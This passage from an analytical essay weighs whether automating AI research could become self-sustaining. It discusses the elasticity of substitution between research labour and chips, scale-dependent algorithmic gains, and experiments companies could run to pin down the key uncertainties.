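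The simulation is more useful for showing that, of its six inputs, the rate of efficiency growth matters most. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all five other inputs would remove only 24%.

Tadepalli's result is compatible with the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues, because a loop can be too weak now and still be on course to cross the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the loop's strength in 2025 and 2026, when people still did much of the research, while Tadepalli projects where the trends would lead once AI had taken over nearly all of it. But Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power for their experiments, which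 many economists consider the most likely bottleneck.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

If AI supplies huge amounts of research labour but the number of chips stays the same, progress depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from AI companies' past spending.

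One study compared research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to computing power, using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over this period. If companies use 2% more compute per employee when the relative cost of labour rises by 1%, the elasticity of substitution is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarce input increasingly limits progress.

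The estimate was 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace chips fairly easily. Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. They replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, because researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models have been growing. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

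The two results imply very different gains from extra research labour. Suppose a company gets ten times as much research labour with the same chips, and the two inputs matter equally at the start. Research effort rises 4.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all if it is zero.

The difference comes from how prices changed relative to wages. Chips got cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as one would expect if they were replacing labour with computing power. But a near-frontier experiment got more expensive relative to wages, because the models grew faster than chips got cheaper. On that view, companies spent more on experiments because they couldn't use labour instead.

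If raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of the models shouldn't have changed the answer so much, which favors the version with near-frontier experiments. But that version relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024, which put research at a third of training, and they applied it to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. Another estimate, in Cunningham and colleagues, is that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments that year and only 10% to final training runs. Being wrong by the same factor every year would do no harm, but if the true ratio has shifted over time, the result could be meaningless.

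Forethought gives several reasons why a shortage of chips might not stop the loop. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, any researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. AI researchers could also waste less computing power by catching bugs before an experiment starts and ending it as soon as the answer is clear. And they could move to work that needs few chips, such as improving the tools around a model.

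Whitfill and Wu point out that cheaper experiments don't help if they have to keep up with the largest models, because those models benefit from the same algorithms. But a company could stop scaling up its largest models for a while and use the savings for research.

A company could also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Whitfill and Wu allow for such predictions but assume that they don't get better. If AI let a company learn as much from runs with a ten-thousandth of the computing power, the company could do ten times as many useful experiments with the same chips. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well small experiments predict large ones, and whether AI can improve those predictions.

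The loop is also weaker in the middle case, where the elasticity is one, because the returns are multiplied by labour's share of research effort. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. The returns for language models would then fall from 1.89 to 0.63, well below what a fully automated company with fixed chips would need. With Kwa's estimate of 55% for labour's share, they would be 1.04.

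An elasticity near zero is hard to reconcile with the acceleration at Anthropic that METR attributed mostly to AI's help. But Anthropic was adding chips throughout, so the acceleration is only weak evidence about a company with a fixed number of chips.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested in 2025 whether algorithmic improvements help small training runs as much as large ones. They trained older kinds of models with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the differences to the largest runs. According to Tadepalli, the team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, made up of a factor of 2,700 from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the run and a factor of about 2.6 from changes that help equally at every size.

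This matters for two of the three terms. If a company's chips stayed fixed, it might get only the gains available at its current scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same research for rates of 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Using those rates in their formula, with research inputs still tripling, raises the threshold from 15% to 18% at frontier scale and to 42% at small scale.

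The elasticity of 6.5 is doubtful for the same reason. It assumes that better algorithms and more computing power are interchangeable. If doubling efficiency at fixed scale adds only half as many ECI points as doubling training compute, the threshold is 31%.

The 42% figure is probably too pessimistic as a forecast, because companies short of chips would have more reason to look for small-scale improvements, as academic groups already do. The finding is still a reason to doubt any estimate of the returns that treats all past gains as available on fixed hardware, including the value of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use.

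### The measurements that would help most

More statistics on the past won't settle these questions. Staff, chips, training runs and algorithmic efficiency all grew together, so it is very hard to tell how much each contributed. Companies could make the answers clearer by publishing figures they already have and by varying one input at a time.

| Uncertain number | What would pin it down |
|---|---|
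| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | The training compute of models released since 2024 |
| Efficiency gains with fixed chips | The same algorithms tested in training runs of several sizes |
| Growth of research effort | Yearly research spending on staff, experiments and running agents |
| Response of research effort to capability | Trials that give researchers older or newer models |
| How well labour can replace chips | Teams with randomly assigned amounts of each |

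Companies could collect the figures on training compute and spending at almost no cost, though they may not want competitors to see them. Cunningham and colleagues would also need to know how prices changed. If a company triples its spending on chips while computing power gets a third cheaper, it can buy 4.5 times as much computing power. No standard price index covers AI research, where wages and the price of computing move in opposite directions.

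A trial with successive models would measure the weakest of the three terms, the productivity gain per ECI point, by direct comparison instead of relying on a staff poll and an assumption about February 2025. For example, if researchers got 20% more done with a model three points higher on the ECI, the gain would be about 6% per point.

A company could measure how well labour can replace chips by randomly giving some teams more people, some more computing power, and some both. This would be expensive, and a company may have too few teams for a clear answer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of extra people, which would make it possible to run many more teams. The result would then apply to AI labour, the kind that matters most for the loop.

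A survey of research managers would be cheaper still. Managers would estimate how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice both. If the answers were 1.5, 1.2 and 1.8 times, the speedups would multiply (1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8), as with an elasticity of substitution of one. If doubling either input alone gave 1.1 times but doubling both gave 1.8, more of one would help little without more of the other. Managers could be as wrong about this as developers were about their own speed, so the survey would be a stopgap.

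Other experiments could show how much progress comes from data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from. A company could test this by training four small models, one for each combination of old or new algorithms with old or new data. If most of the gain came from filtering, it would be largely a one-time boost. If it came from new practice problems for reinforcement learning, AI might be able to keep supplying more of them.

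METR has run a test that others could repeat with each new model. It had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors' time cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but they found almost no more after spending a few thousand dollars on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that running more agents currently adds little to research.

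The test has limits, since the agents' results come from a single run and the human costs come from interviews. But if each new model got further before it stalled, the distance gained per ECI point would directly measure how AI's ability to improve algorithms responds to capability. With this method, it is hardest to test whether an improvement found on a model as small as NanoGPT still works in the largest training runs, because only a few companies can afford those runs.
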